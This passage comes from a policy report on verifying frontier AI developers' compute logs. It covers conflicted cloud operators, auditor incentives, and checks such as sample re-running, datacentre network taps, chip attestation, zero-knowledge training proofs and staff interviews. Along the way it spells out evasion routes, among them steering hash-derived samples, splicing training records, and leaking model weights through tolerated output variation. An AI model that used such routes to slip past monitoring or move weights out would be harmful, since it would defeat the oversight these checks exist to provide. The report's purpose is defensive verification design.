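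Long-term contracts also make the invoice weaker evidence of usage. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", and Amazon's minimum averages about $11 billion a year. If a developer with a similar contract used $9 billion of computing in a year, a $500 million error in either direction would not change what it owed. Neither company would have a financial reason to correct the count, although the operator would still need accurate schedules to run the site.

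Some of the financing creates opposed interests again. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic would benefit from a high revenue figure, and Google would have to pay if Anthropic met the target, so Google has a reason to check the figure. Anthropic withheld the targets, so an outsider can't tell when a small error would be worth a lot of money.

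A verifier shouldn't count on competition to keep an operator honest, though it might make the operator more willing to expose a false log. If a regulator delayed Anthropic's next model, some customers would presumably switch to Google's Gemini models, but Google would lose about $1.3 billion on its Anthropic shares for every $10 billion that Anthropic lost in value. Google would come out ahead only if the extra Gemini business were worth more than that loss. Google also has to comply with any general limit on compute and may not want regulators to enforce it strictly.

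### When a false signature pays

Economists have studied this problem in companies where a supervisor watches a worker for the owner. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the worker's productivity. The supervisor can't forge evidence but can hide it, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the evidence as the worker would pay to keep it hidden. The owner can also change the worker's contract so that the worker gains less from keeping the evidence hidden.

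This model fits a compute ceiling fairly well because the operator's easiest lie is to leave a job out. It fits a compute floor less well because the operator would have to lie by inventing chip-hours.

A regulator is more likely to threaten a penalty than to offer a reward. In the simplest version, a false signature pays if

*signer's share of the gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed*

If an operator would gain $50 million and has a 2% chance of exposure, only a loss above $2.5 billion would deter it:

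*$50 million ÷ 0.02 = $2.5 billion*

At a 20% chance of exposure, a loss of $250 million would be enough. By Tirole's reasoning, a reward of slightly more than $50 million for revealing the false record would also be enough, and the regulator could pay it out of the developer's fine.

Ordinary penalties may be too small to deter a false record. Suppose the operator gains $50 million from one, a 20% profit margin on $250 million of computing. A fine of twice the transaction's value, as American export law allows, would be $500 million. That would deter the operator only if the chance of exposure were above 10%.

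The calculation changes when the operator owns part of the developer, because it shares in the gain without receiving a bribe. Investigators who look for a suspicious payment would find nothing. The operator would also lose money on its shares if the truth came out. Leaving aside its profit on the computing, the extra penalty needed to deter it is

*stake × (developer's gain ÷ chance of exposure − developer's loss if exposed)*

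Suppose an operator owns 14.6% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's valuation at its listing. If a false log avoided a delay and added 1%, or $15 billion, to the developer's value, the operator's stake would gain about $2.2 billion. Suppose also that exposure would cut the developer's value by 20%, or $300 billion. At a 2% chance of exposure, deterring the operator would require a further penalty of about $66 billion, which no regulator is likely to impose. At 5%, no further penalty would be needed, because the operator's expected loss on the shares would equal the gain.

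In this example, which uses invented figures, three percentage points of extra detection have as much effect as a $66 billion fine. A large stake gives the operator roughly the same incentives as the developer, so the countersignature adds little beyond the developer's own signature, though the figures also suggest that such a stake doesn't always make an operator less honest.

The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know. If each person who knows about a false log has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody does is 2% with two people and about 39% with 50:

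*1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39*

Regulators could raise these odds by protecting employees who report false logs and paying them part of the fine. A company might want $50 million to turn down a deal, but an engineer would probably report a false log for much less.

A developer that uses several operators needs only one of them to help hide a job. Anthropic manages its computing capacity "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", according to a company filing that Rijo quotes. A dishonest developer with a similar arrangement could place its undeclared job with the operator that depended most on the developer. The other operators could sign accurate logs without knowing that anything was missing.

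### What could keep an interested operator honest

An operator's reputation is usually worth more to it than any one customer. About 98% of Amazon's revenue, for example, comes from elsewhere, and other customers might leave if they learned that Amazon falsified records. Some are rival developers, which would especially resent a competitor getting around a limit they had to follow.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar reason to be careful. It earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, out of roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and the firm collapsed in 2002 after Enron did. If the partners had weighed $52 million against the whole firm, a 1% chance of collapse should have been enough to stop them. They may have thought being caught was even less likely. It probably also mattered that the partners who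 handled Enron gained a lot from keeping the client, while tens of thousands of colleagues bore the loss.

A cloud company could have the same problem if the sales manager responsible for a developer's account also approved its log. The signer should therefore work outside the sales department, and the signer's bonus should not depend on that customer's spending. Making the signer personally liable would help too, because a fine on the company falls mostly on shareholders who never saw the log.

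Audited accounts provide a partial check. Auditors can ask OpenAI to confirm the $6 billion that Microsoft has recorded as owed, and OpenAI doesn't want to overstate its debts. But financial auditors check money rather than chip-hours, and they focus on errors large enough to matter to investors. $50 million is less than 0.01% of annual revenue for a company of Amazon's size.

Public accounts also leave out many relationships. Cape Fear Advisors found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named only four of these in their filings. Anthropic alone named eight, its partners alone named four, and neither side named the other two. Akamai, for example, reported its contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai. A verifier therefore can't find all the interested parties by reading the developer's accounts. These gaps don't imply that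 anybody broke the rules, because a contract can be important to one company's investors and trivial to the other's.

Even when two companies disclose the same item, their figures can differ considerably. On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a borrower must account for its own creditworthiness, and the two companies may have used different methods. The $15.7 billion gap still gives an idea of how much audited figures can depend on judgement.

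### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on auditors who have a financial stake in what they report comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Certain factories there had to submit annual pollution audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

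The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the regulator randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a practice known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

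Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulate pollution. According to independent measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were adjusting readings so that factories passed.

The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Presumably their managers expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

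The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks alone. Gujarat also had many auditors, and another inspector could measure a chimney again within weeks. Compute auditing would have neither advantage. Still, the effect was so large that it is hard to believe professional standards would be enough if developers chose and paid the people who checked their logs.

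### Receipts in Chile and costs in Ecuador

Value-added tax gives some customers a reason to make sure a sale is recorded. A business charges the tax on its sales and deducts the tax it paid on its purchases. If a Chilean supplier leaves a $100 sale off its books, it avoids $19 of tax at Chile's 19% rate, but a business customer can't claim its $19 deduction without a receipt. The two companies gain nothing overall, so the customer normally insists on the receipt. A household can't claim the deduction, so the supplier can offer it a discount for paying cash without a receipt.

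Pomeranz (2015) tested this in *No Taxation without Information*. In one experiment, the Chilean tax authority sent letters threatening closer scrutiny to a random selection from more than 400,000 firms. The letters increased the tax that firms reported on sales to consumers much more than on sales between businesses, where receipts had apparently already discouraged cheating.

In another experiment, the authority chose roughly half of about 5,600 small firms suspected of evasion at random and warned them that it would audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax, but their customers did not. A firm that expects an audit wants a record of everything it bought, because purchases lower its tax, so its suppliers have to report those sales.

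A compute ceiling resembles the sale to a household, since neither company needs an accurate receipt. A regulator could change this by giving operators their own ceilings and counting every chip-hour against them unless the operator names the customer who used it. An operator that left a job out of the log would then use up part of its own ceiling. A developer wrongly named as the customer would also have a reason to complain.

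This would work best for an operator close to its own ceiling. It would not stop an operator from naming a shell company, and it would do nothing about a developer that runs its own datacentre.

Ecuador's corporate income tax shows what can happen when a regulator checks only one number. The tax authority notified firms that their returns showed less revenue than other sources, such as their customers, had reported. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that firms which amended their returns raised their reported revenue, often to exactly the authority's figure. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Costs were harder to check, and the authority collected very little additional tax. The study was a natural experiment, not a randomised trial, but the adjustments match the notices so closely that another explanation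 is hard to find.

Developers could respond to a countersignature in a similar way. Suppose a developer reports 60 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation, but has to correct the hours to 70 million to match the operator's records. It could lower its reported utilisation to 43%, which would keep its total FLOP about the same. Or it could label the extra 10 million hours as exploratory research, which doesn't count toward the EU's threshold. In either case, correcting the hours wouldn't change the amount of compute the regulator counts.

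A verifier should stay alert even when the chip-hours match. When a developer corrects one field, the verifier should look for compensating changes in the fields that nobody else has checked.

### Choosing and paying an auditor

The Gujarat reforms can't apply directly to the operator, because a verifier can't assign a developer's chips to a randomly chosen cloud company. The operator has the scheduling records because it runs the chips, so it should be a witness, and a separate auditor should compare those records with the developer's log.

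The verifier should choose that auditor. It could remove firms with a financial interest in the developer or the operator from an approved list, then draw a name at random. The test for financial interest should cover all shares, loans and options, as well as how much of the auditor's revenue comes from either company. Relying on voting rights would be a serious mistake. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the sections of Anthropic's prospectus on major shareholders and related parties leave out Amazon and Google because they depend on voting shares. American export rules already bar chip-testing laboratories from having a stake in the parties to a sale.

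The ban should apply only above a minimum shareholding. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, many people will own a few through a pension fund, and excluding all of them would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Large accounting firms are a harder case because many sell consulting services to cloud companies. If three of the five firms on the approved list work for the operator, the verifier has only two to choose from, and the developer could easily build relationships with both before it learned which one would visit.

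A central fund should pay auditors a fixed rate that covers a thorough audit. If the developer pays more for a quick, favourable report, or can refuse to hire the same firm again, the auditor has the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. The fund could charge developers and operators by the number of chips they hold, since charging by declared use would give them another reason to understate that use. If there are few developers, one company may provide much of the money, so the law should not let it withhold payment during a dispute.

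Rotation limits how close an auditor can become to a client. The verifier can't rotate the operator when a developer has a contract with it until 2036, but it can change the audit firm every three years or so. Changing firms every year would probably do more harm than good, because a new auditor takes time to learn how a large datacentre works. With only three qualified firms, each would return after six years and might avoid upsetting a future client. The verifier should also rotate individual staff and stop them from taking jobs with a company they have recently audited.

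Back-checks matter most in a small market, because they still work when the choice of auditor is limited. If a second team repeats 20% of an auditor's readings at random, an auditor who falsifies one reading has a 20% chance of exposure. One who falsifies five has a 67% chance:

*1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67*

Nobody can repeat a measurement of a finished job, so the second team has to take its readings while the job is running. It can check chip counts and leases later. It should come from a different firm or from the regulator's own staff, because if the same few companies always check each other, they may learn to overlook each other's mistakes.

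### Penalties for companies that are hard to replace

A regulator can remove a small laboratory from its list without much disruption. Banning Amazon or Microsoft from running AI workloads would be much harder, because it would also hurt thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. A large operator that knows this may not take the threat of a ban seriously.

Accounting had this problem after Andersen's collapse left only four large firms. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted selling illegal tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors deferred prosecuting the firm. Many observers thought the prosecutors did not want to risk leaving only three large firms.

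Smaller penalties that the regulator is willing to impose are likely to deter operators more. The regulator could fine the operator for each missing chip-hour, prosecute the individuals who signed, and stop accepting the operator's countersignatures for a year. The operator could stay in business, but its customers would have to pay for closer inspections, and some would complain or move new work elsewhere.

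The fine for a false record should depend on how much computation the operator hid rather than how much it profited from running it. An operator might earn only $8 million from 4 million undeclared chip-hours while its shares in the developer rose in value by billions of dollars.

### Can outsiders do the work?

Cloud companies could reasonably object that an independent auditor would know less than they do, because they built the scheduling software and know which faults are common. An auditor would see mostly what the company chose to show, might misread it, and could leak another customer's secrets. Relying on the auditor instead of the company could therefore make the record less accurate.

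The Gujarat experiment partly answers this question. Some audit firms worked in both groups of factories, and they reported more accurately when the regulator assigned and paid them. They evidently already had the skill to measure pollution. Much of a compute audit also requires no unusual expertise. An accountant can compare leases with invoices, and a technician can match serial numbers to a chip ledger.

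The objection is stronger for two fields in the log, the declared purpose of a job and utilisation. Checking whether a run trained model M may require an engineer who can read the developer's code, and most people with that skill work for AI companies or hope to. The regulator would have to pay competitive salaries or borrow specialists, who would have to wait before returning to industry. Until it has such people, it should treat those two fields as the developer's own claims, even if an auditor has approved the rest of the log.

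The auditor's access is mostly a legal question. The law can require operators to open their scheduling records and let the auditor choose the sample, and it can make it an offence to steer the auditor away from particular machines. The alleged use of a "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case suggests a right to visit is not enough. Operators can replace other customers' names with codes, as long as the auditor can ask for the names behind entries that don't match.

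The auditor's access matters most at companies such as Google and Meta that run their own chips, because the auditor may be the only outsider to examine the log. The auditor could compare it with records from electricity suppliers and chip sellers. The electricity supplier's records seem more reliable. The supplier also earns money from the developer, but it has already billed for the power and probably doesn't care which model used it. Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered, but several now own shares in the developers they supply.

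## What evidence can check a log without trusting either signer?

Even an independent auditor works mostly from records that the developer and the operator made. If both companies want to hide the same job, their records may agree, so the verifier needs evidence that neither company could have invented. It can repeat part of the declared work, record the traffic entering and leaving the datacentre, have the chips sign records of what they ran, ask for a mathematical proof, or question the staff. Each method still requires trusting something, such as a cable, a chip manufacturer or an employee.

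### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. The developer stores the inputs, outputs and settings of its declared jobs and gives the verifier hashes of them, so the verifier can detect any later changes. The verifier picks jobs at random, and the developer sends the stored data for those jobs to a separate cluster, which reruns them and compares the results.

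Both sides have to be able to rely on that cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so the developer can't falsify the result. The developer supervises the cluster's use and limits what leaves it, perhaps to a single pass or fail, so the verifier can't take the model. In 2025 they listed building such clusters among the field's open problems.

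A fairly small sample can be enough. If a share *p* of the entries is false and the verifier checks *k* random entries, then

*chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If 0.1% of the entries are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one about 96% of the time:

*1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96*

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the log, as long as the log is much longer than the sample. The same 3,200 checks work about as well on ten million entries as on ten billion. Finding a share ten times smaller takes ten times as many checks.

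The formula gives less assurance if the developer needs to falsify only one entry. In a log of a million entries with one false one, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, and that entry could be a very large training run labelled as something else. The verifier should therefore sample chip-hours instead of entries, and check the job each one belongs to. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8% of a year's chip-hours in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, so 40 chip-hours sampled at random from that year have a 96% chance of including at least one from the run, even if the developer mislabels it.

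The developer must not be able to influence the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) examines a system that derives the sample from the developer's own hashes. A dishonest developer can make a small change, see which items the software would select, and try again until the selection misses the false ones. With GPT-2, a small older model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a developer would need about a third of a second on average to evade a sample that had a 96% chance of catching the false items. The verifier should lock in the hashes before drawing a fresh random number to select the sample.

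Sampling cannot reveal work that the developer left out of the log, because the verifier can draw only from the entries it has.

### Re-running training

A verifier can check a frontier training run by repeating part of it, since nobody would repeat the whole run. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and see whether the result approximately matches the second one.

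A match doesn't quite prove that the run took place, because a developer might construct convincing records of training it never did. Baker and colleagues discuss how a developer could splice together records from different runs, so that only the joins would be false. If one segment in 10,000 contains a join, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. It would work better to run tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

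The developer could also submit training code that simply copies finished parameters hidden in the data. To make this harder, the verifier can require random starting parameters and a random order for the training data. It can also check that each checkpoint fits the most recent data best, as normally happens in training. But a fixed random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. By 2025, researchers had tested these defences only in limited experiments, so re-running is weaker evidence for training than for inference.

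Repeating a job also doesn't show how much computing the developer used the first time. A developer could run a job once, save the answer and declare that it ran the job twice. That would free half the declared chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs and limiting how many the verifier will accept.

### Why the same model gives different answers

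Re-running is complicated because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the result. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001.

A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests it is handling. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the serving software also contributes to tiny differences in the results, for instance by splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing earlier results from a cache. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to one prompt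 over 1,000 runs, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

A verifier that insisted on exact matches would accuse honest developers, but accepting any plausible answer would leave room for a cheaper model or a hidden message. Karvonen and colleagues address this by fixing the random choices. Models usually pick each token partly by chance, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, the verifier can repeat the same choices, and only rounding should cause differences. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where a token differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

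The verifier scores the differences over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version with its parameters cut to four bits. It was less reliable for subtle changes. When the verifier had to allow for several types of chip, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in a 30-billion-parameter model, though other ways of combining the scores worked better. The method is ready to use for models that anyone can download, but for a private model, the trusted cluster would need the developer's own copy.

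Comparing the model's internal calculations takes even less text. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit version this way. But a match shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it, because a dishonest developer could take text from anywhere and run it through the right model afterwards.

Another approach is to make the software always add numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted this, which gives up some of the parallel work that makes the chips fast. *CoRun* (2026) describes a padding method that keeps the shape of the calculation the same however many requests arrive. In a test of 32 prompts on each of three models, each prompt produced identical tokens whether it ran alone or among 32. The answers were at most eight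 tokens long, so the result is promising but not strong evidence about long answers.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that reproducing results exactly often doesn't require special software. Ordinary software gave bit-for-bit identical results under the same conditions, except in a few cases where the order of addition was unpredictable. To recreate those conditions, the log has to record the chip model, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the developer split the model across chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step.

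Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In tests on intermediate results from a small model, it reproduced every bit, so a verifier may not need the same chips as the developer. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the overhead of imitation. An expert who spoke to Baker and colleagues put the overhead of imitating AI chips at around 10,000 times, so the number of processors needed could be much higher.

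Exact results could also expose hidden work. If a developer slips its own request into a batch with customers' requests, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding in the customers' answers. In Cankaya's tests, however, batch size stopped affecting how models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Software that gives the same answer at any batch size removes this clue entirely, so a regulator might reasonably prefer software whose answers can vary with batch size.

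These results cover inference on Nvidia chips. Training more often uses operations that finish in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose predictable alternatives.

### Tapping the datacentre's connections

To find an omitted job, the verifier needs a record that the developer can't leave anything out of. Cankaya and four colleagues designed a device to make one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It sits on the cables between a datacentre and the outside world, preferably where the traffic isn't encrypted.

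The device first removes places where someone could hide a message. It overwrites unneeded fields in each packet with random or fixed values and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the contents. Both sides can record the time.

Later, the verifier picks a hash and asks the developer to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model gave one customer a 120-token answer and the next a 70-token answer. The hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The developer sends both prompts and answers to a trusted facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the hashes match, the traffic was what the developer reported.

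Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the device's work. For the random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

The design works only if data can't leave except through the tapped cables, so somebody has to guard the building against hidden radio links, signals sent through the power lines, and employees carrying out storage drives. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem and the trusted facility to others. They focus on datacentres that answer requests from outside customers.

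If those assumptions hold, a developer would struggle to take a secretly trained model out of the datacentre, because it couldn't explain the traffic. It could keep the model inside and use it to answer customers, but the answers wouldn't match the declared model's outputs when the facility re-ran the requests. The tap is much less useful if the hidden work has a small result. A developer that used a month of computing to learn whether one training method beats another would need to send out only a yes or no.

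Answers themselves can also carry hidden data as long as the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is

*200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second*

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be transferred out in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully busy and the developer controls every answer. Exact re-running would close most of this gap, so the tap's effectiveness depends partly on research on reproducible answers.

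Storage should be affordable. For 100,000 chips, the developer would have to keep at most about 1.26 million terabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a datacentre, and better data formats could reduce this cost considerably.

This is still an untested design, though many of its parts exist and stock exchanges already use similar taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but say the whole system still needs testing, including by people trying to defeat it.

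Taps between the chips would give more direct evidence of hidden training, because chips exchange large amounts of data during training. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Tapping individual chips would also mean modifying some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware. Nobody had worked out how to confirm from such samples that the chips ran only the declared program.

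### Having the chips sign

Every instruction passes through the chips, so they can provide the most complete evidence of what they ran. With attestation, the verifier approves the system software, and a feature called secure boot prevents the chip from starting with anything else. That software records each job and signs a certificate with a key that the chip's owner can't read. The verifier compares the certificates with the log.

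The developer could withhold certificates, just as it could withhold log entries. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip keep a count of its certificates that nobody can reduce, which would expose a missing one. A stricter version would slow chips down unless the verifier regularly confirmed receiving their certificates. Chips in a secret datacentre would then soon become nearly useless, even if nobody found the building. But whoever sent the confirmations could also shut down a rival's AI industry by withholding them, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

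Attestation shifts trust from the signers to the manufacturer and to the chip's ability to resist tampering by its owner, who has physical access to it and may have plenty of time and money. Current chips weren't built to report usage reliably under those conditions. The H100's confidential-computing mode protects a customer's code and data from the operator, but Monfared and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how much the chip was used. Its designers also excluded advanced physical attacks from what it is meant to withstand, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on similar hardware.

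An update can usually fix a software flaw, but a flaw in the chip itself may be permanent. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even with a secure chip, it is difficult for the system software to work out which data in the chip's memory is the model, and the developer may have disguised it.

Some of this already works when companies cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests while keeping information private. So attestation might be useful fairly soon to a domestic regulator that mainly worries about careless or mildly dishonest companies, but it isn't yet good enough to catch a government that controls the building and wants to cheat.

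### Proving a training run without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it trained a model with the declared code, data and amount of computation while keeping all the details secret. The verifier would need to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer.

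Proving what a model computed has been slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 800 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, after more than 900 seconds of preparation. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take over a month. Training is even harder to prove, and an earlier estimate put the overhead at roughly 500,000 times the computation used for training.

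Proving only a sample of a calculation takes much less computation than proving all of it. Lim and Yong divided one calculation by a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random. Producing the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds, and the checker didn't need the model's parameters. But if a single part between the first and last was false, the sample had only a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same falsehood. The system also isn't zero-knowledge, so a proof may reveal something about the parameters.

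These proofs usually cover a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests on a smaller model, the converted version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore applies to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way around both problems. The developer first publishes hashes of its training data, starting parameters and training plan, and proves that it carried out one complete step as planned. During training, its chips hash intermediate results at every step. The verifier later picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats that step and proves that the numbers match the hashes and follow correctly from one another, in the same arithmetic the chips used. If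 at least 1% of the numbers in the step are wrong, a verifier who picks 4,605 of them at random is almost certain to notice.

Each proof can also include a running total of FLOP, which cannot exceed a declared maximum in any valid proof. This would be very useful for a compute ceiling, because the verifier could check the total instead of relying on the developer's own estimate. The verifier would learn the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not its design.

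Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips. Both figures are optimistic guesses until someone builds the system. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass of training this way, which nobody had yet done for a model with even a million parameters. The design also covers only dense models in their main training phase at one site, while many of the most capable models are mixtures of experts that go through a lot of reinforcement learning.

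It also needs a network tap, this time on the cables between servers. Without one, the developer produces all the hashes itself and could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. A proof about one run also doesn't rule out a second run on other chips.

### Asking the staff

People can report all three kinds of lie, and using their reports requires no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and leave out many of the people who build datacentres, maintain them or supply their equipment.

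An employee who doesn't know of a violation may still know something that contradicts the log. An engineer who spent June on a training run would notice if the log listed the chips as idle that month. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing employees the declarations about their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither side can see. Since an employer could monitor or block messages, employees would visit an office run by the verifier. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

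Paying whistleblowers has a precedent in financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, from fines their information helped it collect. Rewards also attract false accusations, so the verifier should pay only when other evidence confirms the report.

Interviews can produce evidence even from staff who don't intend to reveal anything. Colleagues can agree on a story, but they may contradict each other when asked who scheduled a job or why a cluster was down for a week. The verifier has to allow for honest mistakes, because few people remember exactly what ran months earlier.

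It is hard to say how well any of this would work against a determined developer. A company could restrict the secret to a small, loyal group, and a government could watch its members' families. AI systems are also doing more of the engineering, so fewer people need to know what the chips are doing. Electricians and maintenance staff will probably remain, and they may notice a building full of chips even if they can't tell what those chips compute.

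### Which lies each method can catch

Apart from chips that need permission to run, none of the technical methods above would expose a datacentre that the developer never declared. To find such datacentres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from the factory until the owner destroys them. The table includes this method because it is close to export-control custody.

| Method | False entry | Omitted job | Undeclared datacentre | Confidential information exposed |
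|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample | Yes, more reliably for inference | No | No | Models, code, training data and customers' prompts, inside the trusted cluster |
| Tap at the boundary | Yes, combined with re-running | Only if its results leave the site | No | Timing and volume of traffic to the verifier; sampled contents to the trusted facility |
| Attestation by chips | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, with a count that nobody can reduce | Only if chips need permission to run | Signed records of code and data, or just test results |
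| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, for the runs it covers | Partly, through its network tap | No | Number of layers and approximate size of the model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Whatever employees disclose, possibly including trade secrets |
| Tracing chips | No | No | Yes, if the list of chips is complete | Who owns the chips and where they are |

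Re-running, a boundary tap, chip tracing and staff reports would together cover all three lies. Until the tap exists, chip-hour accounting can take its place, with help from electricity meters. Suppose a developer uses 5,000 chips for a month on a secret job. If it leaves the job out of the log, 3.6 million chip-hours are unexplained. If it fills the gap with invented inference, the verifier can sample those chip-hours and ask for the prompts and answers. The developer can then hide the job only within the uncertainty about utilisation, which gives it less room than an unchecked log would.

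A regulator could start with inference samples, chip counts and staff reports, because these need the least new technology. Developers would probably object most to re-running, because their models and their customers' prompts would have to leave their datacentres, even if no outsider ever read them. A regulator could reduce that exposure by putting the trusted cluster at the developer's site and letting only the pass or fail result out.
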